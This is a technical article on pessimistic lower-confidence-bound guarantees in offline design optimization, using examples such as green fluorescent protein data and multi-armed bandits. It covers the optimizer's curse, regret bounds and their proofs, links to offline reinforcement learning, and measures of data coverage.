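# Pessimistic lower-confidence-bound guarantees for offline design optimization

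## Choosing a design from fixed data, and why the highest prediction misleads

Offline design optimization is the problem of choosing a new object, such as a protein, a material or a computer chip, using only a fixed set of past measurements, without testing any candidates before the final choice. Machine learning researchers usually call this offline model-based optimization, and it comes up wherever tests are slow or expensive. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, define the problem using an unknown function f, where f(x) is the true quality of a design x. The dataset is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each containing a design and a measurement of its quality. An algorithm takes this list and returns a new design, which is judged by its true quality.

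Engineers usually propose a design, test it and use the result to choose the next one, so a mistaken prediction wastes one test and the result then corrects it. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the offline problem as a "zero-round" version of this loop, in which the first proposal is final.

### A dataset of glowing proteins

The green fluorescent protein (GFP) of the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* is a convenient example. In *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein*, Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues (2016) randomly mutated the GFP gene, sorted cells carrying the mutant genes by brightness, and sequenced the genes. This gave them brightness measurements for 51,715 different protein sequences. A design here is an amino acid sequence, its true quality is the protein's brightness on a logarithmic scale, and the task is to name a new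 sequence that glows more brightly than any already measured.

The dataset is large but omits almost all possible sequences. It contains 90% of the sequences that differ from the original protein by one mutation, about 2% of those that differ by two, and about 0.004% of those that differ by three. At ten mutations, it contains 352 of about 2 × 10²⁴ possible sequences.

The measurements also contain noise. Sarkisyan and colleagues measured the unmutated protein 2,442 times and estimated from the spread that noise makes up about 1% of the variance in the dataset. Most of the total variance is the difference between proteins that glow and proteins that do not, so noise is a larger share of the differences among the bright proteins that interest a designer. Averaging does little to reduce this noise because the median variant in the dataset has a single replicate, according to *Heterogeneity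 of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues, 2022).

To predict values for the missing sequences, a designer fits a surrogate, a model that gives a prediction m(x) for any design x. The surrogate is usually a neural network whose parameters minimize the average squared difference between m(xᵢ) and yᵢ over the dataset. By ordinary standards, this works well for GFP. Sarkisyan and colleagues found that adding up the separate effects of the mutations explained 70% of the variance, while a small neural network explained 93.5%. An optimizer, such as gradient ascent or a genetic algorithm, then searches for designs with high m(x). The greedy choice is the design with the highest prediction, regardless of how uncertain that prediction is.

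### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the surrogate has no bias at any design. For each x, the prediction m(x) equals f(x) plus an error, and the error averages to zero over the datasets that the experiment might have produced. Write g for the greedy choice and x* for the design that is truly best. Since g has the highest prediction, m(g) is at least m(x*) in every dataset. Averaging over datasets gives

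E[m(g)] ≥ E[m(x*)] = f(x*) ≥ E[f(g)].

So the winner's prediction is, on average, at least as high as the true quality of the best design, x*, while the winner's own true quality is at most that high. The winner's average prediction equals its average true quality only if x* wins every time. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and stressed that it occurs even when the individual estimates have no flaw, because taking the maximum favors designs whose errors happen to be positive.

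Suppose 100 designs all have true quality zero, and each prediction has an independent normal error with standard deviation one. The largest error should be near 2.3, the value that a single error exceeds one time in 100, but the long upper tail raises its average to about 2.5. The greedy choice therefore has an average prediction of about 2.5 and a true quality of zero. The average maximum is 0.85 with three designs and about 4.2 with 51,715. It grows without bound as the number of designs N increases, but slowly, roughly like the square root of 2 log N.

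In the GFP data, Sarkisyan and colleagues took 2,442 readings of the same unmutated protein, and the variance among them corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are normal, the highest reading should be about 3.5 standard deviations above the truth, which would make that copy of the protein look more than twice as bright as it is.

The curse is weaker when candidates differ in quality, as real ones do. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original article, give figures for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart. When the values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when candidates are close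 in quality, as they mostly are after a search has discarded the poor designs.

A design can disappoint even when it was a good choice. In the example with 100 equal designs, the greedy choice is as good as any other, and only its predicted quality is wrong. Its regret, the true quality of the best design minus that of the chosen one, is zero. By the inequality above, when predictions have no bias, expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret, and it can be much larger. Choosing the highest prediction starts to lead to worse designs when some predictions are much less certain than others, because the highest prediction is then usually one of the least certain.

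Measuring a past winner again is a natural way to check whether noise inflated its score. In Arcadia Science's *Efficient GFP variant design with a simple neural network ensemble* (2025), the brightest variant from the GFP dataset was dimmer than the baseline protein. Selection on noise would produce this result. But the company measured brightness with a plate reader, while Sarkisyan and colleagues had sorted individual cells, so the change of method may explain some or all of it.

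### Errors far from the data

The errors so far have been noise, which repeated measurement would average away. A surrogate can also be wrong about a design unlike any in the dataset, because the pattern the network learned does not hold there. This is called extrapolation error, and measuring the designs in the dataset again does not reduce it.

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, showed how predictions become unreliable far from the training data, using GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. They trained 100 networks with the same architecture on the same variants, each with one or two mutations, and changed only the random starting values. Within two mutations of the natural protein, the networks gave nearly the same predictions. Further out, the predictions diverged, and some became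 too extreme to be plausible. The data determined the surrogate's predictions near the natural protein, but elsewhere they depended largely on the random starting values. When the team built and tested designs from several kinds of model, the success rate was high at five and ten mutations and fell steeply beyond that. Some extrapolation clearly works, but it is hard to know how much.

An optimizer makes matters worse because it searches the whole space for high predictions, and so tends to end up where the extrapolation error is large and positive. Trabucco and colleagues compare the resulting designs to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network fail. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from a standard DNA design task, where the aim is to find a 50-letter sequence that leads cells to produce more protein. A network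 trained on about 260,000 measured sequences gave a score of 0.78 to a sequence made entirely of the letter A and 0.86 to one made entirely of T, although the highest score in the dataset is 0.73. Nobody has measured those two sequences in this task, but few biologists would expect them to do well.

A test on held-out data, meaning measured designs that the surrogate did not see in training, can warn of misleading predictions only for designs that resemble the held-out ones. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues trained separate networks on variants of several fluorescent proteins and then built designs up to 48 mutations away from each starting protein. The network for ppluGFP2 explained 90% of the held-out variance, and 8% of its designs at 48 mutations glowed. The network for cgreGFP explained slightly less, 86%, but 50 to 60% of its designs glowed. These rates are rough because there were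 only 12 designs at each distance, but the held-out scores did not predict the difference.

A design's distance from the training data is not a reliable warning on its own either. Arcadia Science trained an ensemble of five networks on the original GFP dataset and tested ten new variants, each with four mutations, a range in which the dataset has almost 10,000 examples. Three of the five variants with high predictions barely glowed, and two of the five with low predictions were at least as bright as the baseline. Ten proteins are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a design can have thousands of measured neighbours and still be poorly predicted.

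Selection and extrapolation error call for different remedies. If noise is the only problem, a second model trained on fresh data gives a fair estimate for the winner, because its errors are unrelated to the choice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how this remedy fails. Most models include regularization, a deliberate smoothing that keeps them from fitting noise, and it introduces a bias that can be small on past decisions and large on the new decisions that an optimizer prefers. Two models trained on separate halves of the data share this bias, so the second repeats the first one's error.

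Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a synthetic setting where no assignment rule could produce higher employment than random assignment. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem come from the same kind of evaluation and range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may be real, but this kind of evaluation cannot establish that they are.

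### Bounds, regret and comparators

A natural response is to give each prediction m(x) an error width b(x), chosen so that f(x) lies between m(x) − b(x) and m(x) + b(x) with a stated probability, say 95%. This range is a confidence interval, and its lower end, m(x) − b(x), is the lower confidence bound (LCB). Pessimism here means choosing the design with the highest LCB instead of the highest prediction.

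The stated probability has to apply to all the designs at once. If each interval holds 95% of the time, about five in 100 will fail, and picking the maximum is quite likely to select a design whose interval fails. With 100 independent normal errors, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard deviations either side of the prediction, rather than about 2, for all 100 to hold with 95% probability.

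Suppose one design has true quality 1 and a prediction error with standard deviation 0.1, while 99 others have true quality 0 and errors with standard deviation 1. The highest prediction among the 99 is typically about 2.5, so the greedy choice is almost always one of them, and the regret is 1. Subtracting 3.5 standard deviations from every prediction gives the good design a lower bound of about 0.65, while the highest lower bound among the others is about −1. The pessimistic choice is the good design in more than 99 datasets out of 100.

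If the good design had been the one with a poor measurement, the result would have been very different. Regret compares the chosen design with the best one, and the data may contain no information about the best one. In that case, no method can guarantee low regret. The theory therefore also uses a less demanding benchmark, called the comparator, which can be any design or distribution over designs. For GFP, it might be the unmutated protein or a variant with many repeated measurements. Pessimistic guarantees limit how much worse the chosen design can be than the comparator, and the limit depends on how precisely the data determine the comparator's quality.

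### Bandits and offline reinforcement learning

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, a finite list of options ("arms", after the levers of slot machines) with noisy payoffs. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study it with a fixed dataset. There are k arms, arm i has nᵢ observations, and the learner must name a single arm. The prediction for an arm is the average of its observations. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation one, then the width

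bᵢ = √(2 log(2k/δ) / nᵢ)

makes all k intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. (Xiao and colleagues write the logarithm without the factor 2, a minor difference.) For 100 arms with one observation each and δ = 0.05, the width is about 4.1. Four times as many observations halve it, while adding arms widens it only slowly.

Three rules differ only in how they use the width. The greedy rule ignores it and picks the arm with the highest average, the LCB rule subtracts it from each average before picking the highest, and the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds it. Adding the width makes sense when further tests are possible, because an uncertain arm is worth trying, but that reason doesn't apply when no more tests will be run.

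Most of the theory of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, a harder setting. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe it as learning to make a sequence of decisions from historical records. For example, a learner might use patients' treatment histories because experimenting freely on patients would be dangerous. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action affects the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and its value is its average total reward. The earlier policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy.

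Design optimization is offline reinforcement learning with one step and no state. A design is a single action, a policy is a probability distribution over designs, and the value of a policy is the average of f(x) under that distribution. For GFP, the laboratory's random mutation procedure takes the place of the behaviour policy. Having only one step also makes a new policy easier to evaluate. One standard way to do this reweights the old records by the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. If that ratio is at most C per step, it stays at most C with one step, but over H steps the ratios multiply and can reach C to the power H, which quickly makes the estimate useless.

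Every arm in the bandit of Xiao and colleagues has at least one observation, and the error width is calculated from the number of observations. But there are about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ variants of GFP with exactly six mutations, and the dataset contains only 4,643 of them. The rest have no observations, so the formula gives them no finite width. Any conclusion about their brightness has to rest on measurements of other proteins and an assumption about how brightness changes from one sequence to another.

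## The guarantee and its proof

Take the error widths as given for now, and assume only that f(x) lies between m(x) − b(x) and m(x) + b(x) at every candidate x at once. The widths may come from counting observations, from a model of how brightness varies with sequence, or from anywhere else. Write L(x) for the lower confidence bound and p for the pessimistic choice. Then for every design x,

f(p) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x).

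The pessimistic choice is worse than any comparator by at most twice that comparator's error width. The bound does not include the chosen design's error width.

### The proof

The theorem follows from three inequalities:

f(p) ≥ m(p) − b(p)

m(p) − b(p) ≥ m(x) − b(x)

m(x) − b(x) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x)

The top line holds because the interval is valid at the chosen design p, so p's true quality is at least its lower bound. Since p isn't known in advance, the lower bound must be valid at every design that could be chosen. The middle line follows from the selection rule alone, which picks the design with the highest lower bound. If the optimizer stops early at a design whose lower bound is ε below the maximum, the guarantee weakens by ε. The bottom line uses the upper end of the interval, which must be valid only at the comparator x. There, f(x) is at most m(x) + b(x), so m(x) is at least f(x) − b(x),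 and subtracting b(x) from both sides gives m(x) − b(x) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x).

The intervals are the only source of randomness in this argument. If they all hold simultaneously with probability 95%, the conclusion holds for all comparators at once with at least that probability, so a designer can pick the comparator after seeing the data without weakening the guarantee. In the other 5% of cases, the theorem guarantees nothing. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) converts such a guarantee into a bound on average regret by adding the failure probability times the largest possible loss. One of its examples sets the failure probability to one over the number of measurements, which makes the added term negligible.

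The bound contains two widths because the comparator's prediction may be too low by as much as b(x), and the rule then subtracts b(x) again. Suppose the prediction for x is too low by exactly b(x), and another design with zero width has a true quality just above f(x) − 2b(x). The rule picks that design and loses almost 2b(x), so no proof that uses only the intervals can improve the factor of 2. If the comparator's prediction is exactly right, the loss is at most b(x).

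If the comparator is the truly best design x*, the regret is at most 2b(x*). Another comparator may give a tighter bound. For example, if x* has a width of 3 but a design only 0.2 worse has a width of 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2 + 2(0.1) = 0.4, rather than 6. The inequality also holds for a distribution over designs, because it holds for each design and therefore for their average.

### Valid everywhere, tight at the comparator

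The proof works for any lower bound, not only one of the form m(x) − b(x). If a function L never exceeds f, the design that maximizes L falls short of a comparator x by at most f(x) − L(x), the amount by which L underestimates f at x. Jiang and Xie give this argument for bandits and treat it as a general lesson about optimizing lower bounds. The lower bound must be valid at every candidate, but it needs to be tight only at the comparator.

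A designer can therefore admit complete ignorance about most candidates with little loss. For GFP, the designer can validly give every unmeasured sequence an infinite width. The rule will then always choose a measured protein. The guarantee against other measured proteins is as good as before, but it doesn't limit how much better an unmeasured sequence could be.

A mistake in the other direction can be very costly. If a single candidate has a lower bound far above its true quality, an optimizer searching for high lower bounds may well find it. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general inequality that shows the difference. Let s(x) be any score at all, and let c be the design with the highest score. Then

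f(x*) − f(c) ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − s(x)] + max over x of [s(x) − f(x)].

The minimum is small if at least one good design's score is not far too low, but the maximum is small only if no design's score is far too high. A valid lower bound makes the maximum zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the theorem above.

Buckman and colleagues also show that the inequality can hold with equality. Their example has two designs with true qualities 0 and 1, both with a score of 1. The right-hand side is 1, and so is the regret if the tie goes to the worse design. (Their text breaks the tie the other way, which gives a regret of 0 and looks like a slip.)

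Lower bounds can be valid without being useful. Subtracting a huge constant from every prediction produces valid lower bounds, but, as Buckman and colleagues point out, it achieves nothing, because the ranking of the designs stays the same and the underestimate at the comparator grows by the constant. For the same reason, pessimistic and greedy selection give the same design whenever all the widths are equal. Pessimism changes the choice only when the data determine the values of some designs more precisely than others.

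### The bound for the greedy choice

A similar chain works for the greedy choice g, the design with the highest prediction:

f(g) ≥ m(g) − b(g) ≥ m(x) − b(g) ≥ f(x) − b(x) − b(g).

The bound now includes the comparator's width once instead of twice, plus the width of the chosen design, b(g). Nothing in the greedy rule keeps b(g) small. Before the data arrive, the only safe bound on b(g) is the largest width among the candidates other than x, since there is no shortfall if the rule picks x itself. A useful guarantee in advance therefore requires small errors everywhere.

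Once the choice is made, b(g) may turn out to be smaller than b(x), which makes the greedy bound the better of the two. But the pessimistic choice satisfies that bound as well. Its lower bound is at least as high as that of g, so

f(p) ≥ L(p) ≥ L(g) ≥ f(x) − b(x) − b(g).

The greedy choice may still do better on a particular dataset, but it has a better guarantee of this kind only when it is compared with itself, because the shortfall is then zero.

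Between the two rules lies a family that subtracts only a fraction α of the width. The same algebra shows that its choice c satisfies

f(c) ≥ f(x) − (1 + α)b(x) − (1 − α)b(c).

Buckman and colleagues prove a version of this for sequential decisions, with α between 0 (greedy) and 1 (pessimistic). Setting α to −1 gives the UCB rule, whose loss is at most 2b(c), which depends only on the width of the chosen design.

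An example from Buckman and colleagues shows how badly the greedy rule can do. There are 1,000 arms, and each pull pays 0 or 1. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.99 and was pulled 10,000 times in the dataset. The other 999 each pay 1 with probability 0.01 and were pulled once. About ten of those single pulls will pay 1, giving these arms a perfect average, while the good arm almost certainly has at least one failure among its 10,000 pulls. The greedy rule therefore picks a bad arm in all but about four datasets in 100,000, and adding more pulls of the good arm does not help.

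For payoffs between 0 and 1, the width given earlier for bandits can be halved. With δ = 0.05, it is then about 0.023 for the good arm and 2.3 for each of the others. The good arm's lower bound is therefore at least −0.023 and a bad arm's is at most −1.3, so the pessimistic rule always picks the good arm. It would pick the same arm even if that arm were bad and the other 999 were good. This is consistent with the theorem, because twice the width for any of those 999 arms is 4.6, far more than the largest possible loss of 1.

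The example looks contrived, as the paper presenting it acknowledges. Li and colleagues present one in which the dataset grows naturally and the greedy rule still fails. The best arm always pays 0.99, and the others pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the data come from the best arm, a quarter from the next, an eighth from the one after, and so on. Until the number of measurements reaches about 2 to the power of the number of arms, some arm has at least a one in ten chance of appearing exactly once. Half the time that single payoff is 1, which beats 0.99. The average regret of the greedy rule therefore stays above 0.02, while that of the pessimistic rule shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of measurements. With 50 arms, this lower bound on the greedy rule's regret applies up to about 10¹⁵ measurements.

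### Three designs

For a smaller numerical example of the theorem, suppose each measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the width is two standard errors, or 2 × 0.5/√n for a design with n measurements. Design A has 100 measurements, B has four and C has one.

| Design | Measurements | Average | Width b | Lower bound | Largest shortfall of the pessimistic choice | Largest shortfall of the greedy choice |
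|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The greedy rule picks C and the pessimistic rule picks A. The last two columns show the most that each rule's choice can fall below the design in that row, if the intervals hold. These limits depend only on the numbers of measurements, so the designer could calculate them before seeing any readings. The theorem ensures that the pessimistic choice, whichever design it is, will be at most 0.2 worse than A. The greedy rule's limit against A is 1.1, because it might pick C, as it does here. Against C, the greedy rule has the lower limit, 1.5, because it can fall short of C only by picking A or B, which have narrower intervals.

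After the readings arrive, the limits become tighter. B's true quality is at most 0.85 + 0.50 = 1.35, and A's is at least 0.60, so A is at most 0.75 worse than B. By the same calculation, A is at most 1.50 worse than C. These limits are never larger than two widths and are the ones to use at this stage.

With a width of two standard errors, each interval holds with a probability of about 95%, but all three hold together only about 87% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires widths of about 2.39 standard errors. The lower bounds then fall to 0.58, 0.25 and −0.09, and A still has the highest.

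Even so, C is probably better than A. Its average is 0.40 higher, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.50, so if the designer had no prior expectations about quality, the probability that C is better would be about 79%. A designer who follows the pessimistic rule gives up that chance of a better design to limit the loss in the other 21% of cases.

### A floor and a limit on the shortfall

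The theorem and its proof give two guarantees. The first is that the true quality of A is at least 0.60. The second limits how much worse the chosen design can be than a comparator whose true quality is unknown.

The floor is the first line of the proof, f(p) ≥ L(p). It needs no comparator and requires only that the lower ends of the intervals be valid, which in the example holds for all three designs together with a probability of about 93%. Any selection rule has such a floor (the greedy choice's is 0.10), and the pessimistic rule makes it as high as possible. An engineer who needs a quality of at least 0.5 can use A because its floor meets that requirement, without checking whether B or C is better.

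The limit on the shortfall also uses the other two lines of the proof. It can be small even when the floor is too low to be useful, and large when the floor is high. If all three designs had 100 measurements and averages close to zero, the pessimistic choice would be within 0.2 of the best of them, but its floor would be about −0.1, so it could still be a poor design. In the original example the floor is fairly high, but the choice may still be 1.50 worse than C.

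### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

Buckman and colleagues applied their general inequality to multi-step problems by treating each policy as a candidate and its estimated value as the score. For greedy algorithms, the resulting bound includes the largest uncertainty over all policies. Subtracting the full uncertainty removes that term. Earlier work on safe and robust reinforcement learning had already used pessimism, and they do not claim to have invented it. Their contribution was to explain how pessimism changes what the data must contain.

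They also argue that the greedy bound describes ordinary problems as well as contrived ones. Most policies have high uncertainty because there are far more policies than data, so a greedy algorithm will probably overestimate several of the uncertain ones and pick one of those. Since good policies are rare, its pick will probably be bad. This argument is plausible but not a theorem, and it depends on how common good policies are among the uncertain ones.

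Their experiments mostly agree with it. In a grid of 64 squares and in four simplified Atari games, they varied the data-collection policy from random to optimal or near-optimal. The greedy algorithm did well on random data and poorly on data from the best policies, which leave most alternatives untested. Pessimistic algorithms did well on the latter and did somewhat better than the recorded behaviour when the data were more varied. In the game Freeway, however, the pessimistic algorithm barely improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the greedy one was nearly optimal on some of the mixed datasets.

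The researchers knew of no valid way to compute error widths for neural networks, so in the game experiments they penalized policies for differing from the recorded behaviour instead. They show that this amounts to using a trivial, very loose width. With a large enough penalty, the lower bounds are valid, but they do not become tight at a good comparator as data accumulate, so the algorithm may never reach the optimal policy even with unlimited data.

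*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the theorem in a form close to the one above. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. In each state, it estimates each action's reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts an error width, limits the result to the range of possible values and picks the action with the highest result. It then uses that result as the state's value when it computes the preceding step. If the widths are valid for all states, actions and steps at once, the regret is at most twice the expected sum of the widths along the optimal policy's path. With one step and no state, this bound is 2b(x*).

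Their analysis splits the regret into three parts. In the one-step case, for any score s and any chosen design c, the split is

f(x*) − f(c) = [s(c) − f(c)] + [f(x*) − s(x*)] + [s(x*) − s(c)].

Jin and colleagues call the parts spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error, in that order. Spurious correlation is the overestimate at the chosen design, so named because the choice and the errors come from the same data. If the designer chose without looking at the data, this part would average to zero with an unbiased score. For the greedy rule, its average is the expected disappointment of the optimizer's curse. Intrinsic uncertainty is the underestimate at the best design. The best design does not depend on the data, so this part averages to zero with an unbiased score, though it can be large in any one dataset. Optimization error is never positive if c has the highest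 score.

Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C in the earlier example are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The greedy rule picks C. Its spurious correlation is 1.10 − 0.30 = 0.80, its intrinsic uncertainty is zero and its optimization error is 0.70 − 1.10 = −0.40, which sum to a regret of 0.40. The pessimistic rule uses the lower bounds as scores and picks A. Its spurious correlation is −0.10, its intrinsic uncertainty is 0.10, and the regret is zero.

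Subtracting the widths makes spurious correlation zero or negative whenever the intervals hold, but it raises intrinsic uncertainty from an average of zero to an average of b(x*). Pessimism is therefore worthwhile when the best design has a small width and some competing designs have large ones.

### A limit for every algorithm

Jin and colleagues also proved that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the regret caused by intrinsic uncertainty. Their proof covers problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features, and it uses an error width that depends on how much information the data provide about an option's features. They show that for every algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset for which the regret, divided by the sum of the optimal policy's widths without their scaling factor, is on average at least a fixed constant.

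The proof constructs two problems that produce almost the same data but have different best actions. Only the first action matters in either problem, so the idea also applies to choosing a design. Suppose designs A and B each have n measurements, and either A is better than B by one standard error or B is better than A by the same amount. The data are so similar in the two cases that any rule will choose the worse design at least 24% of the time in one of them. Its average regret in that case is at least 0.24 standard errors. More data shrink the standard error, but a pair of problems with a correspondingly smaller difference is equally hard.

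The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of features and the number of steps, with a further logarithmic term. Jin and colleagues describe the learned policy as a "best effort" that no other can beat, which is true only up to this factor. Li and colleagues note that greedy and optimistic rules are as good as pessimistic ones by the usual worst-case standard for bandits, so the lower bound does not single out pessimism.

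### What disappears with a single step

Much of the difficulty of offline reinforcement learning comes from the sequence of decisions. Design optimization involves only one decision, so the sum of widths over steps reduces to a single width. That width is also smaller, because in Jin and colleagues' algorithm for linear problems the width grows with the total number of steps.

Design optimization also avoids error propagation, because its model fits measured qualities directly rather than other estimates. In a problem with many steps, the estimated value of an action today includes an estimate of the value tomorrow, so an error in a late step enters the estimates for all the earlier ones. The estimated future values also come from the same data as the regression that uses them, which makes it harder to prove that the widths are valid. Jin and colleagues can avoid this dependence by using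 a separate part of the dataset for each step, but this leaves less data for each.

The guarantee also doesn't require Bellman completeness, the condition that if the model class contains a function describing future value, it also contains the function obtained by adding today's reward to the expected future value. Without this condition, the estimates from repeated fitting can diverge. Jiang and Xie cite a classic result where this happens even with unlimited data and a one-parameter linear model that contains the correct answer. A larger model class may not fix the problem, because the condition must also hold for the added functions.

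With one step, the corresponding requirement is only that the model class contain f or a function close to it. Enlarging the class can only make this more likely, but it usually also widens the intervals, because more functions then fit the data.

A designer can also compute the error width of any candidate, which is not always possible for a policy. How well the data determine a policy's value depends on the states the policy would visit, and these depend on dynamics the learner does not know. An amino acid sequence is fully known before anyone makes the protein, so a model that assigns error widths to sequences can assign one to any candidate, even one that has not been measured.

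## What it means for data to cover a design

The pessimistic choice falls short of a comparator by at most twice the comparator's error width, so the guarantee is useful only for comparators with small widths. Coverage is how much the dataset reveals about a given design. Researchers measure it in several ways, and each measure leads to a width of roughly the form

b(x) ≈ √(C(x) / N),

multiplied by a factor that makes all the intervals hold together. Here N is the total number of measurements and C(x) is a coverage coefficient, which is small when coverage is good. The ratio N/C(x) acts as an effective number of measurements of x. The measures differ in how far a measurement of one design counts as evidence about another.

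### Counts and density ratios

If a designer assumes nothing about how designs resemble one another, only measurements of x itself are evidence about x. Coverage is then n(x), the number of times x appears in the dataset, and the coefficient is C(x) = N/n(x). For k designs and noise with a standard deviation of one, this gives the bandit width from earlier, √(2 log(2k/δ)/n(x)). A design with no measurements has an infinite coefficient.

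A count describes a dataset that already exists, whereas theorems usually describe the process that produces one. Suppose the laboratory picks each design to measure independently at random, choosing x with probability μ(x). The coefficient is then C(x) = 1/μ(x), and the expected count is N/C(x). As long as N is at least 8C(x) log(1/δ), the actual count is at least half the expected one with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

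b(x) ≤ 2√(C(x) log(2k/δ) / N).

In Buckman and colleagues' 1,000-arm example, one arm has 10,000 of the 10,999 observations. If μ matches those proportions, that arm's coefficient is 1.1 and every other arm's is 10,999.

The same idea works when the comparator is a distribution q over designs. The coefficient is then the largest density ratio,

C(q) = max over x of q(x)/μ(x),

which equals 1/μ(x) if q puts all its probability on x. Reweighting the measurements by q(x)/μ(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the average quality under q, with a standard error of at most order √(C(q)/N).

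The largest ratio can make coverage look worse than it is. Suppose q puts 99% of its probability on designs with a ratio of 1 and 1% on designs with a ratio of 100. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio over the data distribution, which determines the standard error, is only about 2. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) therefore includes a version of its guarantee that uses the root mean square of the ratio instead of the maximum.

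### Shared features

Counts and density ratios give no credit for similar designs. Now suppose a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x), describes each design, and true quality is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. Every measurement then helps to determine the weights, and so is evidence about other designs too. Let Σ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the dataset, a d-by-d matrix that records how much the data vary in each direction (loosely, the data covariance). The coefficient is

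C(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x).

C(x) is smaller the more the data vary in the direction of φ(x). If the noise has standard deviation one, the least-squares prediction at x has a standard error of exactly √(C(x)/N).

Suppose a metallurgist measures the strength of an alloy after heating it to 100 different temperatures, with an average of 500 °C and a standard deviation of 20 °C. If strength is a straight-line function of temperature, the features are the constant 1 and the temperature. The coefficient for a given temperature is then 1 plus its distance from the average in standard deviations, squared.

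| Temperature | Distance from the average | C(x) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 520 °C | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 560 °C | 3 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 700 °C | 10 | 101 | 1.00 |

None of these temperatures has to be in the dataset. The coefficient's average over the designs in the dataset is always d, which is 2 here. If we measured coverage only by counting how often each design appears, a dataset of 100 different temperatures would give a coefficient of 100 for every measured design and infinity for all the others.

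A standard error describes one prediction, while pessimism needs intervals that hold everywhere. Li and colleagues prove that the width

b(x) = √(2d log(d/δ) · C(x) / N)

is valid for all designs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of candidates k no longer appears, so the list of candidates can be infinite. What matters instead is the number of features.

Counts are a special case in which each design has its own feature, equal to 1 for that design and 0 for all others. Then d = k and C(x) = N/n(x), but the formula above gives a width about √k times the bandit width. Li and colleagues remove this factor by measuring the length of the vector Σ^(−1/2)φ(x) as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, rather than as the square root of the sum of their squares. With one feature per design, their rule is the ordinary LCB rule. They also prove that its regret bound is never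 worse than the squared version's, apart from logarithmic factors.

If the data do not vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse and designs that differ in that direction have no finite width. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ makes the width finite, but this width is valid only if the unknown weights are not too large.

*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) applies the feature measure to a design method. The method fits a linear surrogate to measured designs, uses it to label a larger set of unmeasured ones, and trains a generative model to produce designs with a requested quality a. The paper bounds the difference between the requested quality and the average true quality of the generated designs. One term in the bound is proportional to the square root of the average coefficient of those designs. That average is at most of order d plus a term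 that grows with a², so requesting higher quality worsens coverage, as moving to higher temperatures does in the table. The bound also includes the generative model's error, which grows linearly in a when a is below d and quadratically above d, at least when the covariance of the features is known.

### Error ratios for a class of models

Most surrogates are not linear in known features. A more general measure starts from the set F of functions that the surrogate could be. Jiang and Xie define it for sequential problems, and with a single decision it becomes

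C(x) = max over h in F of (h(x) − f(x))² / (average of (h − f)² over the data distribution).

The coefficient is large if some function in F nearly matches the true quality on the data but is far from it at x. The GB1 networks of Fahlberg and colleagues illustrate a growing error ratio, because they disagree more with each other on designs further from the natural protein.

The conversion to a width takes two steps. If F is finite and contains f, the average squared error of the best-fitting function over the data distribution is at most of order log(|F|/δ)/N, where |F| is the number of functions in F. By the definition of C(x), the squared error at x is at most C(x) times as large. So

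b(x) ≈ √(C(x) log(|F|/δ) / N).

The earlier measures are special cases of this ratio. If F contains every possible function, the worst h differs from f only at x, and the ratio is 1/μ(x). If F contains the linear functions of φ, the ratio is φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x). Restricting F can only reduce the ratio, so a design with an infinite density ratio can still have a finite width. For a neural network, however, the ratio depends on the unknown f, and nobody has a practical way to maximize it over h.

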